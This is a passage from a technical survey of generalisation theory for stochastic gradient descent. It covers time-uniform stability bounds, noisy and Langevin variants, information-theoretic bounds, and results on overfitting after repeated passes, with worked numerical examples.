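When two runs use the same examples, the term ηyx is the same in both and cancels, so each step multiplies the difference between them by I − ηxxᵀ. On average, a step shrinks the distance to at most ρ = E‖I − ηxxᵀ‖ times its previous value, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector.

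The Lyapunov function is V(w) = 1 + ‖w‖. After one step, its expected value is at most ρV(w) + 1 − ρ + ηE‖yx‖, where ρ is the larger of the factors for the two samples.

SGD picks the changed example with probability 1/n. When it does, the two matrices xxᵀ differ by at most 2, as do the two vectors yx. After one step, the distributions are therefore at most 2η(1 + ‖w‖)/n apart, so γ = 2η/n.

Together, for every T,

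distance ≤ (2η/((1 − ρ)n)) · max{1 + ‖w₀‖, 1 + ηE‖yx‖/(1 − ρ)}.

For a single parameter, let x² = ½ in every example, |y| ≤ √½, η = 0.1 and w₀ = 0. Then ρ = 0.95 and the bound is at most 8/n, or 0.00016 for n = 50,000. An exact calculation for this case shows that the distance is at most 2/n in the long run, so the general method gives a bound four times as large.

With more than one parameter, the condition ρ < 1 fails for batches of a single example x, because I − ηxxᵀ leaves every direction at right angles to x unchanged and so has norm at least 1. Zhu and colleagues call the condition mild, but it requires batches of at least d examples. Averaging over the random picks before taking the norm repairs the argument. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the sample, each step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − ηλ, for any batch size. The argument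 needs λ > 0, which requires at least as many examples in the sample as parameters.

### Strongly convex losses without projection

For strongly convex losses, the same three steps give a distance of order 1/n, which matches the earlier result of Hardt and colleagues. The new proof assumes that the examples are bounded and that the gradient changes smoothly with both the parameters and the example. It does not require projection or bounded gradients.

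The constants are much worse, growing like 1/μ⁴ instead of 1/μ. With μ = 0.01, n = 50,000, a start at zero and all other constants equal to 1, the explicit theorem bounds the distance by about 64,000. The simple growth recursion bounds it by 0.4 in the same setting, even without projection, because SGD stays within 1/μ = 100 of the origin, where gradients have length at most 101.

### Dissipative losses

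A loss is dissipative, in the sense Zhu and colleagues use, if constants m > 0 and K ≥ 0 exist such that for all v and w

⟨∇f(v; z) − ∇f(w; z), v − w⟩ ≥ m‖v − w‖² − K.

If K = 0, the condition is strong convexity. For positive K, small enough gradient steps still bring two points together when they are much further apart than √(K/m), but nearby points may separate. Any smooth loss that is strongly convex outside some ball satisfies the condition, however many local minima it has inside. A strongly convex quadratic plus a smooth penalty that grows more slowly also satisfies it.

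For plain SGD on such losses, they track the squared distance between two runs with the same picks. For small steps, each update multiplies it by at most 1 − ηm, adds up to 2ηK because of the non-convexity, and adds a term of order η/n because of the changed example. These effects balance at

squared distance ≤ 2K/m + (a constant)/(mn).

The bound on the squared distance does not grow with T, but its 2K/m term does not shrink as n grows. If K/m = 0.02, this term is 0.04, so the bound on the distance is always at least √0.04 = 0.2. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is also at least 0.2. Without the 2K/m term, the bound on the distance would be of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, because the calculation bounds the square of the distance.

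Weight decay shows how large the persistent term can be. Suppose the training loss is (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a loss known only to be L-Lipschitz. The best constants are then m = λ/2 and K = 2L²/λ, which make the persistent term a distance of √8·L/λ, about 2.8L/λ. But SGD started at zero stays within L/λ of the origin, so two runs are never more than 2L/λ apart. The theorem therefore adds nothing to this 2L/λ bound unless the loss is much closer to convex than its Lipschitz constant guarantees.

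A worst-case bound must include some persistent term. In the earlier example with two basins, changing one training example can move the end point of a long run from 3 to 1, however large n is. Rounding off the corner between the basins makes the loss smooth and dissipative without changing this outcome.

### A convex class that turns out to be empty

Zhu and colleagues also consider losses between convex and strongly convex, with the condition

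⟨∇f(v; z) − ∇f(w; z), v − w⟩ ≥ μ‖v − w‖ᵖ

for some p between 1 and 2. They prove that SGD's distribution converges, and that in the limit the distance between the two chains is of order n^(−1/p). For p = 1.5 and n = 50,000, with constants of 1, this is about 0.0007. They present it as the first time-uniform result for losses of this kind.

No loss satisfies the condition for all v and w. If the segment between two points at distance r is divided into N equal pieces, the slope in the direction of the segment must rise by at least μ(r/N)^(p−1) along each piece, and therefore by at least μr^(p−1)·N^(2−p) over the whole segment. Because p < 2, this lower bound grows without limit as N increases, so no finite rise can satisfy it. The contradiction disappears if the condition is required only for points more than r₀ apart. For a smooth convex loss, the same proof then leaves a persistent distance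 of order r₀, much as for dissipative losses. The result therefore does not show that a convex loss without strong convexity can have a stability bound that is independent of T and vanishes as n grows.

### The need for another loss

The Wasserstein distance controls the generalisation gap only for Lipschitz losses, but a loss that is strongly convex or dissipative on the whole space has unbounded gradients. Zhu and colleagues therefore train on one loss and bound the gap for a Lipschitz surrogate. The surrogate can be the training loss capped at a constant, min{f, C}. If the training loss is a Lipschitz loss plus a regulariser, the surrogate can be the same loss without the regulariser.

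In the latter case, a bound for the regularised loss does not need an extra term for the size of the regulariser, contrary to what they say, because the regulariser cancels from the gap. The surrogate is therefore no real restriction for regularised Lipschitz losses. For other losses, such as the squared loss in regression, the gap may be small for the truncated loss but large on the rare examples where the loss exceeds C.

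### Why added noise helps

Noise can remove training's dependence on its starting point even when the loss has several basins. In the two-basin example with η = 1/3, we now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s after each gradient step, then project back to the interval from 0 to 4. Just before the noise is added, two runs are at most 3 apart. Their next positions therefore have overlapping distributions, and we can choose the two runs' noise jointly so that they land on the same point with probability at least q, the area shared by two bell curves with standard deviation s and centres 3 apart.

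Once together, the runs separate only if SGD picks the changed example, with probability 1/n. Let pₜ be the probability that they are apart after t steps. Then

pₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − q)pₜ + 1/n,

so pₜ never exceeds 1/(qn). The losses lie between 0 and 9, and uniform stability is therefore at most 9/(qn) for every T. Without noise it was at least 2 after long training. For n = 50,000:

| Noise s | Chance of meeting in one step, q | Bound on stability |
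|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 0.0027 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | no information |

The bound is of order 1/n in every row, but a modest reduction in noise makes its constant enormous. More noise makes the constant smaller but also scatters the final parameters. SGD's random choice of examples is not enough for this argument, because SGD can reach only n points in one step from any given point, and two runs may have none of these in common.

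Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for dissipative losses on the whole space. Instead of the interval, they use a Lyapunov function to show that runs keep returning to a bounded region, where the noise can make them meet. The noise can be non-Gaussian, as long as it has mean zero, finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere. For batches of b examples, the distance is of order b/n, with no persistent term.

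But the constant can be extremely large. Each update adds η times a random vector, so the noise shrinks with the step size η. For Gaussian noise with variance below 1 in every direction, the proof guarantees only a probability below exp(−1/η²) that the runs meet. At η = 0.1 this is e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound on the distance falls below 1 only with more than 10⁴³ examples. This estimate is very pessimistic because the proof requires the runs to meet in a single step, while real runs can approach each other over many steps.

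### Langevin dynamics

SGD with added Gaussian noise has a longer history under the name stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Its usual update is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η(average gradient on the batch) + √(2η/θ) · ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a standard Gaussian vector and a larger θ means less noise. Early generalisation bounds for SGLD grew with T, though often more slowly than those for plain SGD. The first bound that does not is by Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*.

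The proof uses mirror-image noise for the two runs. This makes the distance between them fluctuate at random until they meet, whereas identical noise would cancel from their difference and could not bring them together. The fluctuations bring the runs together when they are close, and the dissipative loss pulls them together when they are far apart. A batch that contains the changed example interrupts this process, but that happens only with probability b/n.

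For Lipschitz losses with weight decay λ, the expected gap is at most of order

min{ηT, n/(n − b)} · (b/n + √(ηd)).

The term √(ηd) comes from comparing the discrete-step algorithm with a continuous-time process. Farghly and Rebeschini suggest steps of order 1/(n²d) to make this term as small as 1/n. For n = 50,000 and a million parameters, this means η ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the step sizes would take fifty billion passes to add up to 1. When b = n, every batch contains the changed example, so the minimum is ηT and the bound grows indefinitely with T.

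The constants are again a problem, because they contain the factor exp(2θL²(β − λ)/λ²) whenever λ < β. For L = β = θ = 1, this factor is about 55 at λ = 0.5 and exp(19,800) at λ = 0.01. It disappears for λ ≥ β, where the weight decay is strong enough to make the regularised loss convex.

A bound that grows with T may therefore be smaller than a fixed one for any realistic training time. The table uses the rates from Farghly and Rebeschini's comparison, with η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and all constants, including the dimension, set to 1. The assumptions differ from row to row.

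| Bound for SGLD | Order | 10 passes | 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues (2018), bounded Lipschitz loss | √(ηT)/n | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| Mou and colleagues (2018), Lipschitz loss with weight decay | √(log(T + 1)/n) | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Pensia and colleagues (2018), Lipschitz loss | √(ηT/n) | 1 | above 1 |
| Farghly and Rebeschini, Lipschitz loss with weight decay | 1/n + √η | 0.32 | 0.32 |

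Later work removes some of these restrictions. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) obtains a rate of n^(−1/2) without requiring the step size to shrink with n. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) recovers known rates for regularised SGLD in a more general framework and shows that dissipativity can replace the regulariser. *Generalization of noisy SGD in unbounded non-convex settings* (Dadi and Cevher, 2025) drops dissipativity as well and instead assumes an isoperimetric inequality, which restricts only the tails of the loss. Its bounds stay finite for any number of steps.

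*Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Huh and Rebeschini, analyses SGD with random noise in the labels. For dissipative losses, it proves a time-uniform bound that grows only polynomially with the parameter dimension d, whereas Farghly and Rebeschini's bound for such losses generally grows exponentially with d.

### Contraction under a different measure of distance

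Measuring distance differently is another way to go beyond strong convexity without noise. The loss log(1 + w²) curves downwards for |w| > 1, so gradient descent can push two points in that region further apart. In continuous time, w moves with velocity −2w/(1 + w²), and the stretched coordinate u = w·exp(w²/2) shrinks exactly as e^(−2t) along every path. The difference between the u-values of any two runs shrinks at the same rate, so gradient descent on this non-convex loss is contractive everywhere when distance is measured in u.

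Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022) built a stability theory on such global contraction, using a measure of length that may vary from point to point. If training contracts at rate c in some such measure, uniform stability is of order 1/(cn) however long training runs. The condition is demanding because the updates on all examples must contract in the same measure. It also rules out training losses with two separate minima, because full-batch descent started at each minimum would stay there and the distance between the two runs would never shrink. The method still covers curved or badly scaled losses with a single minimum.

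### Noise that exists only in the proof

For plain SGD on a general non-convex loss, several papers add noise in the proof alone. They start from an inequality due to Xu and Raginsky (2017). If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

expected gap ≤ √(I/(2n)),

where I is the mutual information between the output and the sample, a measure of how much the output reveals about the training data. For plain SGD it can be infinite. Neu and colleagues (2021) therefore imagine a noisy copy of the run, which uses the gradients of the real run but adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² per coordinate at every step. The noise hides information, so the copy has a finite bound. A penalty then accounts for how much the accumulated noise changes the loss.

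Wang and Mao (2022) sharpened this to a bound of the form

√(ΣₜVₜ/(4nσ²)) + ½Tσ²h.

Here Vₜ is the variance of the t-th update, and h is the difference between the total curvatures of the training loss and the population loss at the output. Both terms depend on the training time T, because the trajectory term sums the variances over all steps and the flatness term includes the noise from all T steps. If Vₜ stays at V, the best σ makes the sum of the two terms about 1.5(T²Vh/(4n))^(1/3), which grows like T^(2/3). In the running example with V = 0.01 and h = 1, the sum exceeds 1 after about 2,400 steps and reaches 35 after ten passes. It grows more slowly if the updates become nearly the same across runs, as they do when all gradients approach zero.

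*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the shape and size of the noise at each step depend on the run so far, so the noise can be smaller in directions where the loss is sensitive. The covariances still add up over the steps, and their sum enters the penalty at the output, so the penalty keeps growing unless the noise shrinks fast enough for the sum to converge. The general bound also has an extra term for noise that depends on the data.

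Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, try to stop noise from accumulating. At each step, their imaginary copy adds fresh noise to the real parameters and discards the noise from earlier steps, so the flatness term contains only one step's noise. The trajectory term is still a sum over all steps, and it grows like √T when the step size, noise and gradient variance are constant. For bounded losses they report an overall rate of n^(−2/3), but this rate does not show how the bound changes as T grows.

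Their theorem for sub-Gaussian losses, which include all bounded losses, cannot be right as stated. Its trajectory term is small if the noise at every step is large compared with the update, while its flatness term depends only on the noise at the last step. If we append one more step with a minute step size to any SGD run, the proof lets us choose enormous noise for all the earlier steps and, for the last, tiny noise that is still much larger than the update. Both terms are then almost zero, so the theorem would imply that the original run had no generalisation gap. But the next step discards the noise added in the proof, so that noise cannot remove the real parameters' dependence on the data. For example, estimating the mean of a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has an expected gap of exactly 1/n.

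*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the sum over steps. Its proof adds noise to the path and also shifts it by an amount that may depend on the whole run, including its outcome. The main bound does not contain T explicitly. It depends on how much the final parameters vary between independently trained models, on the curvature of the loss there and on the population gradient. The bound can still rise during training if the final parameters of different runs spread out along directions of high curvature.

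Six ResNet-18 models were trained on different parts of CIFAR-10 for each choice of settings. Smaller batches reduced the measured generalisation gap but raised Wang and Mao's bound. The new bound followed the measured gap and exceeded it by only a few percentage points. Applied to full-batch gradient descent on convex Lipschitz losses, the same technique gives a bound of 8L²η√T + 8L²ηT/n, which grows with T like the stability bound for non-smooth losses.

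The bound fits closely for ResNet-18, but nearly all of its numerical value comes from a term that depends on the population gradient, which Peng and colleagues estimate on validation data. They acknowledge that the bound therefore cannot certify a model from its training data alone. Anyone with enough held-out examples to evaluate the bound could use them to measure the generalisation gap directly.

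## Does repeated training really cause overfitting

A bound may grow with the number of training steps T because SGD gets worse or only because the bound gets looser. Distinguishing the two requires examining the excess risk itself. For a single pass over the data, a classical argument bounds the excess risk without using the generalisation gap and gives the best possible rate, but it stops applying once the second pass begins. Recent lower bounds show that, for non-smooth convex losses, the risk can also jump as soon as the second pass begins.

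### Why one pass works

During the first pass of SGD, the parameters wₜ₋₁ depend only on the first t − 1 examples, so zₜ is as new to the model as a test example. The gradient on zₜ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk F. Online-to-batch conversion uses this fact in a four-step argument. Let w\* be the best parameters, at distance D from the start, and let gₜ be the gradient or subgradient at step t, of length at most L.

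1. Projection never increases the distance to w\*, so ‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ₋₁ − w\*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ₋₁ − w\*⟩ + η²L².
2. By convexity, the inner product is at least f(wₜ₋₁; zₜ) − f(w\*; zₜ).
3. Adding up n steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, which leaves Σₜ [f(wₜ₋₁; zₜ) − f(w\*; zₜ)] ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²n/2.
4. Because zₜ is independent of wₜ₋₁, the expected value of each term is E F(wₜ₋₁) − F(w\*). Dividing by n and using the convexity of F gives, for the average w̄ of the iterates,

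E F(w̄) − F(w\*) ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

With η = D/(L√n), the right-hand side is DL/√n. The argument doesn't require a smooth loss or a small dimension, and it doesn't use the empirical risk. Steps 1 to 3 hold for any sequence of examples, including one with repeats, but step 4 needs fresh examples.

### A good model with a large gap

*Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) proves that one pass of SGD can find a good model and still leave a large generalisation gap. In the paper's example, SGD with step size η of order 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n, but the model's loss on its training examples exceeds its expected loss on new data by a constant.

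Each example in the construction is a string of random bits, each equal to one with tiny probability. The main part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the coordinates whose bit is one. A new example has almost no ones, so the population risk is close to zero everywhere. But the dimension is exponential in n, so at every step there are coordinates whose bit was one in all the examples so far and will be zero in all later ones. A second part of the loss marks these coordinates and makes SGD move by η along one of them. Later steps do not undo the move, because their examples have a zero bit there. After n steps w has a length of about η√n, most of which counts towards the loss on the early examples.

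The expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one training example, so no form of stability can explain why this model is good. Uniform convergence cannot explain it either, because the gap is large at the point SGD returns. For convex losses, a large expected gap always means that the training loss is above the population risk, which is harmless. Koren and colleagues show that even the empirical minimiser's training loss is on average at most order 1/√n below that of w\*, so with η = 1/√n the population risk exceeds the training loss by no more than that order. If the loss is convex only on average over examples, the training loss can also be below the population risk by a constant, although one pass still finds a good model.

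### The jump after the first pass

Suppose a practitioner tunes the step size for one pass and then makes another. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that this can ruin the model. For convex Lipschitz losses with kinks on a bounded domain, the worst-case excess risk of shuffled SGD, from the end of the second pass up to n passes, is of order

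1/(ηT) + η√T.

The upper bound is the sum of the optimisation error and the known stability rate η√T + ηT/n, in which η√T is the larger term when T < n². The matching lower bound is new. With η = 1/√n, η√T equals √2 after two passes (T = 2n), so the excess risk can be a constant however large n is.

The table shows these rates for n = 50,000 with all constants set to 1. The first column of results uses the one-pass rate, 1/(ηn) + η.

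| Step size | 1 pass | 2 passes | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | 0.009 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| n^(−3/4) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| n^(−1) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With very small steps, more passes help at first because one pass barely moves the parameters. For these losses, stability theory predicts slow improvement, with about n passes needed to reach a rate of 1/√n. The matching lower bound shows that this is the worst-case rate from the second pass on. The prediction is far too pessimistic for the first pass.

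The construction combines two functions. One is a variant of Feldman's loss, whose examples are random sets of vectors. With probability above ½, some vector u is in none of the n training examples. This makes u a spurious minimiser, since half of all new examples contain u and have a high loss there. SGD on this loss alone would stay at the origin, which is a good solution, so a further term has to steer it. In the simplest case this term is

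h(w) = max{0, −w₁, …, −w_d}.

Its pieces are equal at the origin, as in the stability lower bound of Bassily and colleagues, so SGD has a choice of subgradients there. In the first pass, every subgradient it uses is zero and the iterate does not move. By the end of that pass, SGD has seen the whole training set, which determines u. Each later step increases one coordinate in which u is positive. No training example produces a gradient that opposes these steps, because none contains u. With a refined version of h, the distance from the origin keeps growing like η√T in longer runs.

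A gradient depends only on the current parameters and the current example, not directly on earlier examples. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) solves this by adding one coordinate and changing the loss very slightly, so that the current parameters encode the history of the run. SGD then follows the same path whichever subgradients it uses at ties. This method cannot work during the first pass, because half of the examples still to come would contain any given vector and would push the run back.

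The construction needs about 512n parameters, or 26 million for n = 50,000. For a loss with L = 4 on the unit ball and η = 1/√n, the proof gives an excess risk of at least about 0.0032 after two passes. The online-to-batch bound for one pass with the same loss and step size is 8.5/√n, which drops below 0.0032 only when n exceeds about seven million. So the theorem proves that the risk jumps between the first and second passes for large samples, but leaves open how big the jump can be at ordinary sample sizes.

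### Drawing with replacement delays the jump

The same lower bound holds for SGD that draws examples with replacement, but only after order n log n steps. It takes that many steps for SGD to have probably drawn every example at least once.

Overfitting is delayed when SGD samples with replacement from n training examples. If earlier steps used m distinct examples, the next pick is new with probability 1 − m/n, and a new example makes progress on the population risk just as in the first pass. A repeated example can hinder progress only if the current parameters have lower loss than w\* on the examples seen so far, and this advantage is on average at most of order 1/√m. From this, Koren and colleagues derive an excess risk bound of order 1/√n after n steps, for an average of the iterates that gives more weight to early ones.

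Their argument extends to longer runs. After cn steps, a fraction of about e^(−c) of the examples is still unseen, and summing the same inequality bounds the excess risk of the plain average by order e^c/√n, for c at least 1. With η = 1/√n, the excess risk therefore cannot reach a constant before T is of order n log n. Two shuffled passes can overfit badly on a loss where 2n draws with replacement cannot do so for large n. Overfitting here depends on whether the run has used up its new examples, not on how many repeats it contains.

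### Full-batch descent has no safe first pass

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set in its first step, so a loss can steer it towards a spurious minimiser immediately. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) was the first paper to prove this. SGD reaches an excess risk of ε in order 1/ε² steps. With the same number of steps, full-batch descent can have a constant excess risk, and it needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to match SGD. For ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, that is 100 million steps instead of 10,000.

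Their example has a dimension exponential in n, which left room for the hope that overfitting needs absurdly large models. Later constructions removed it:

| Method and source | When the excess risk can be of order η√T | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, Amir and colleagues | from the start | exponential in n |
| Full batch, Schliserman and colleagues | from the start | order nT + n² |
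| Full batch, Livni | from the start | order n + T^(1/3) |
| Shuffled SGD, Vansover-Hager and colleagues | from the end of the second pass | about 512n |
| SGD with replacement, Vansover-Hager and colleagues | after order n log n steps | about 512n |

Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, also made their loss differentiable, so the overfitting does not depend on an unlucky choice of subgradient. Their loss is still far from smooth. The stability bound for smooth losses would rule out this overfitting if the smoothness constant β were below 2/η. Livni shows that for T up to order n^1.5, full-batch descent with η of order 1/√T can have an excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n, the same order as that of the worst empirical minimiser.

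These results do not address the other stability term, ηT/n. Tiny steps can keep η√T small, but Burla and Livni show by construction that long full-batch training can still do harm. Besides the constant excess risk at ηT of order n^1.5, they prove a lower bound of order √(ηT/n^1.5) for any ηT above √n. Earlier proofs needed T to be exponential in n. The lower bound is still well below the upper bound. At ηT = n = 50,000, with constants of 1, the lower bound is 0.07 and the upper bound is 1.

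### What the worst cases leave out

All these losses were constructed for the proofs. The final loss depends on n, T and η, and is designed to store the training set in the parameters. The theorems show that convexity and a Lipschitz constant do not guarantee that a second pass avoids overfitting, but they do not establish how often a second pass causes it.

For one large class it is always safe. Take a Lipschitz convex loss that depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩, such as the hinge loss, with inputs of length at most 1 and w in a ball of radius R. By the Rademacher bound, the expected gap is at most 2LR/√n in any dimension and for any T. Adding the optimisation error of SGD with replacement gives

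expected excess risk ≤ 2LR/√n + D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

With η = 1/√n and the other constants equal to 1, this is at most 3/√n, or 0.013, whether training runs for one pass or a thousand. Kinks alone therefore do not cause overfitting. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether their result could extend to losses of this kind, and the calculation shows that it cannot for sampling with replacement. For shuffled passes, Koren and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Shamir that bounds the training error on such losses by order 1/√(nK) after K passes, which suggests the same answer.

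Held-out data also protects against the jump. Suppose we save the model after each of ten passes and keep the one with the lowest loss on 10,000 held-out examples. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability 95%, the chosen model's expected loss is at most 0.035 higher than that of the best of the ten, and therefore at most 0.035 higher than that of the model from the first pass.

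### Smooth losses

No such jump is possible for smooth convex losses. With η = 1/√n and L = D = 1, stability and optimisation error together bound the excess risk after K passes by

(K + ½ + 1/(2K))/√n,

as long as η is at most 2/β. For n = 50,000 this is 0.012 after two passes and 0.047 after ten, and it exceeds 1 only after more than 220. Whether the true risk can grow like K/√n is a harder question.

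In *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, the published version of the 2023 paper on this problem, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025) give lower bounds on the excess risk. These match the stability analyses in step size and number of steps when no parameters fit all the data, but the domain can be unbounded. This matters, for example, with the one-parameter loss f(w; z) = −zw, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every w has population risk zero, and SGD without projection drifts in the direction of the sample mean, so its expected gap is exactly ηT/n. If projection keeps w between −1 and 1, the expected gap is at most 1/√n for any T. Burla and Livni object that the loss itself can become arbitrarily large in unbounded problems, so we learn little about the algorithm from the growth.

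The smooth case is unresolved on a bounded domain. Livni asked in 2024 what full-batch descent does when ηT/n is constant, Vansover-Hager and colleagues posed the question for multi-pass SGD in 2025, and in February 2026 Burla and Livni still called the extension to smooth losses an important challenge. Progress has come on upper bounds, which cannot settle whether the growth is real. In later passes the parameters depend on the examples that SGD reuses, so proofs usually have to rely on worst-case stability. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) handles this dependence for smooth losses and obtains bounds that depend on the data distribution.

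The outlook is better if some parameters fit all the data. In that case, Zhang and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ for long training. This gap doesn't establish whether longer training hurts, although they interpret it in their abstract as a sign that it does. They also conjecture that the upper bound can be improved.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess risk of the last iterate, which is what people usually keep, instead of the average. With a well-chosen step size, this risk is of order 1/T + σ/√T, up to logarithms, where σ² is the variance of the gradients at w\*. When σ is zero, one pass therefore gives about 1/n instead of 1/√n. The theorem bounds the population risk if all T examples are fresh, but only the training loss if SGD keeps drawing from one training set. Combined with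 the on-average stability bound for noiseless data, which grows only like T/n², the training-loss bound suggests that many extra passes do little harm.

### When more passes help

In linear regression one can compute exactly how much a repeated pass is worth. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, ask how much more data a single pass would need to match K passes over n examples, with the best constant step size in both cases. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, H the covariance matrix of the inputs and λ its smallest eigenvalue, which stays fixed and positive. The excess risk is then approximately

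- σ² tr(H)/(8λ) · log(Kn)/(Kn) if K is much smaller than log n
- σ²d/(2n) if K is much larger than log n

At first, K passes help as much as one pass over K times as much data. The benefit levels off at a factor of tr(H) log n/(4λd), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. For n = 50,000, this factor is 2.7 if the inputs vary equally in all directions, and 27 if the average eigenvalue is ten times the smallest.

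Repetition does no harm here because SGD approaches the least-squares solution, which is a good model when n is much larger than d. It helps because one pass with a constant step size does not finish optimising. According to Yan and colleagues, a single pass with a decaying step size comes within a constant factor of the best possible rate, so extra passes gain at most that factor. Their proof also assumes that K is at most of order n^0.1. If the constant is 1, K can exceed log n under this assumption only when n is above about 10¹⁵, so the plateau is an extrapolation at realistic sample sizes.

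For non-convex losses, repeating examples can make learning possible. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies random inputs whose labels depend on a few hidden directions, with the number of examples n and the dimension d growing in proportion. Over a fixed number of passes, training and test loss follow curves that the paper's equations predict. These equations agree with earlier findings that reusing examples lets SGD learn some hidden directions that a single pass over order d examples would miss. They describe typical data rather than the worst case, and the behaviour of very long runs remains open.

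The largest test on ordinary data comes from language models. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text collection are almost as good as new text. By their fitted formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and unlimited passes to one pass over 16.4 times as much, whatever the size of the collection. Yan and colleagues trained models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens (word fragments) and found instead that the number of useful passes grew with the size of the collection, in proportion to log n.

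Repeating training text enough times eventually raises the loss on new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that each source of text has a number of repeats that minimises the loss, and that going beyond it does more damage for predictable sources such as code than for prose. With the same distinct text and number of repeats, showing the copies one after another instead of spacing them out raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on seen and unseen text, so the runs with the smallest gap had the worse models.

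## Bounds on average and bounds for a single run

For smooth, strongly convex losses, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues shrinks as 1/n and the localised bound of Park and colleagues as 1/√n. The first bounds the expected gap, while the second bounds the gap of a single run. In mean estimation, one algorithm showed both rates because its gap had two terms of different sizes, and the gap of any learning algorithm splits in the same way.

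Let f̄(z) be the loss on example z, averaged over models trained on fresh samples of size n. The gap F(A(S)) − F̂(A(S)) is the sum of two parts:

- the sampling part, E f̄(z) − (1/n) Σᵢ f̄(zᵢ)
- the stability part, which is the same expression with f(A(S); z) − f̄(z) in place of f̄(z)

The function f̄ does not depend on the training sample, so the sampling part has mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality limits it to order B√(log(1/δ)/n). An algorithm that ignores the data has ε = 0 and no stability part, but it still has the sampling part. Strong convexity only reduces ε, so in general it cannot bring the gap of a single run below order 1/√n.

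The exception is a model whose loss varies little between examples. *Algorithmic Stability I* replaces the sampling term with √(V log(1/δ)/n) + B log(1/δ)/n, where V is the variance of the trained model's loss on new examples. For losses between 0 and B, V is at most B times the population risk. If the population risk and ε are both of order 1/n, the gap of a single run is also of order 1/n.

### Where the factor √n comes from

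The oldest bound on the stability part, by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002, treats the whole gap as a function of n independent examples. Replacing one example changes F(A(S)) by at most ε and F̂(A(S)) by at most ε + B/n. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality says that a function which changes by at most c per example exceeds its mean by more than c√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. The mean gap is at most ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

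gap ≤ ε + (2ε + B/n)√(n log(1/δ)/2).

The stability part is now of order ε√n. For ε = 1/√n, this bound never shrinks, however large n is.

The inequality is too pessimistic here because the training and population risks tend to move together. Let each example z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let K be the sum of the training examples. If the trained model has loss ½ + (ε/2)K on every example, both risks fluctuate by order ε√n, but the gap is zero because they are always equal. To produce a gap, the loss must depend on z. With the loss ½ − (ε/2)Kz, the population risk is ½ and the gap is εK²/(2n). Since K² is n on average, the expected gap is ε/2. With probability roughly δ, K² reaches 2n log(1/δ) and the gap reaches ε log(1/δ), which also has no factor of √n.

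### Removing √n and then log n

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, first reduced the stability part to order √ε. They also proved that the mean squared gap is of order ε² + 1/n, which suggested that the stability part should be of order ε. Their 2019 paper proved this up to two logarithmic factors. Bousquet and colleagues removed one of these factors, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (August 2026) removed the other in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. The table gives the stability part for n = 10,000, ε = 1/√n and B = 1, without constants.

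| Bound | Stability part | δ = 1/e | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 1 | 3.7 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2018) | √(Bε log(1/δ)) | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | ε log² n + ε log n · log(1/δ) | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε log n · log(1/δ) | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε log(1/δ) | 0.01 | 0.14 |

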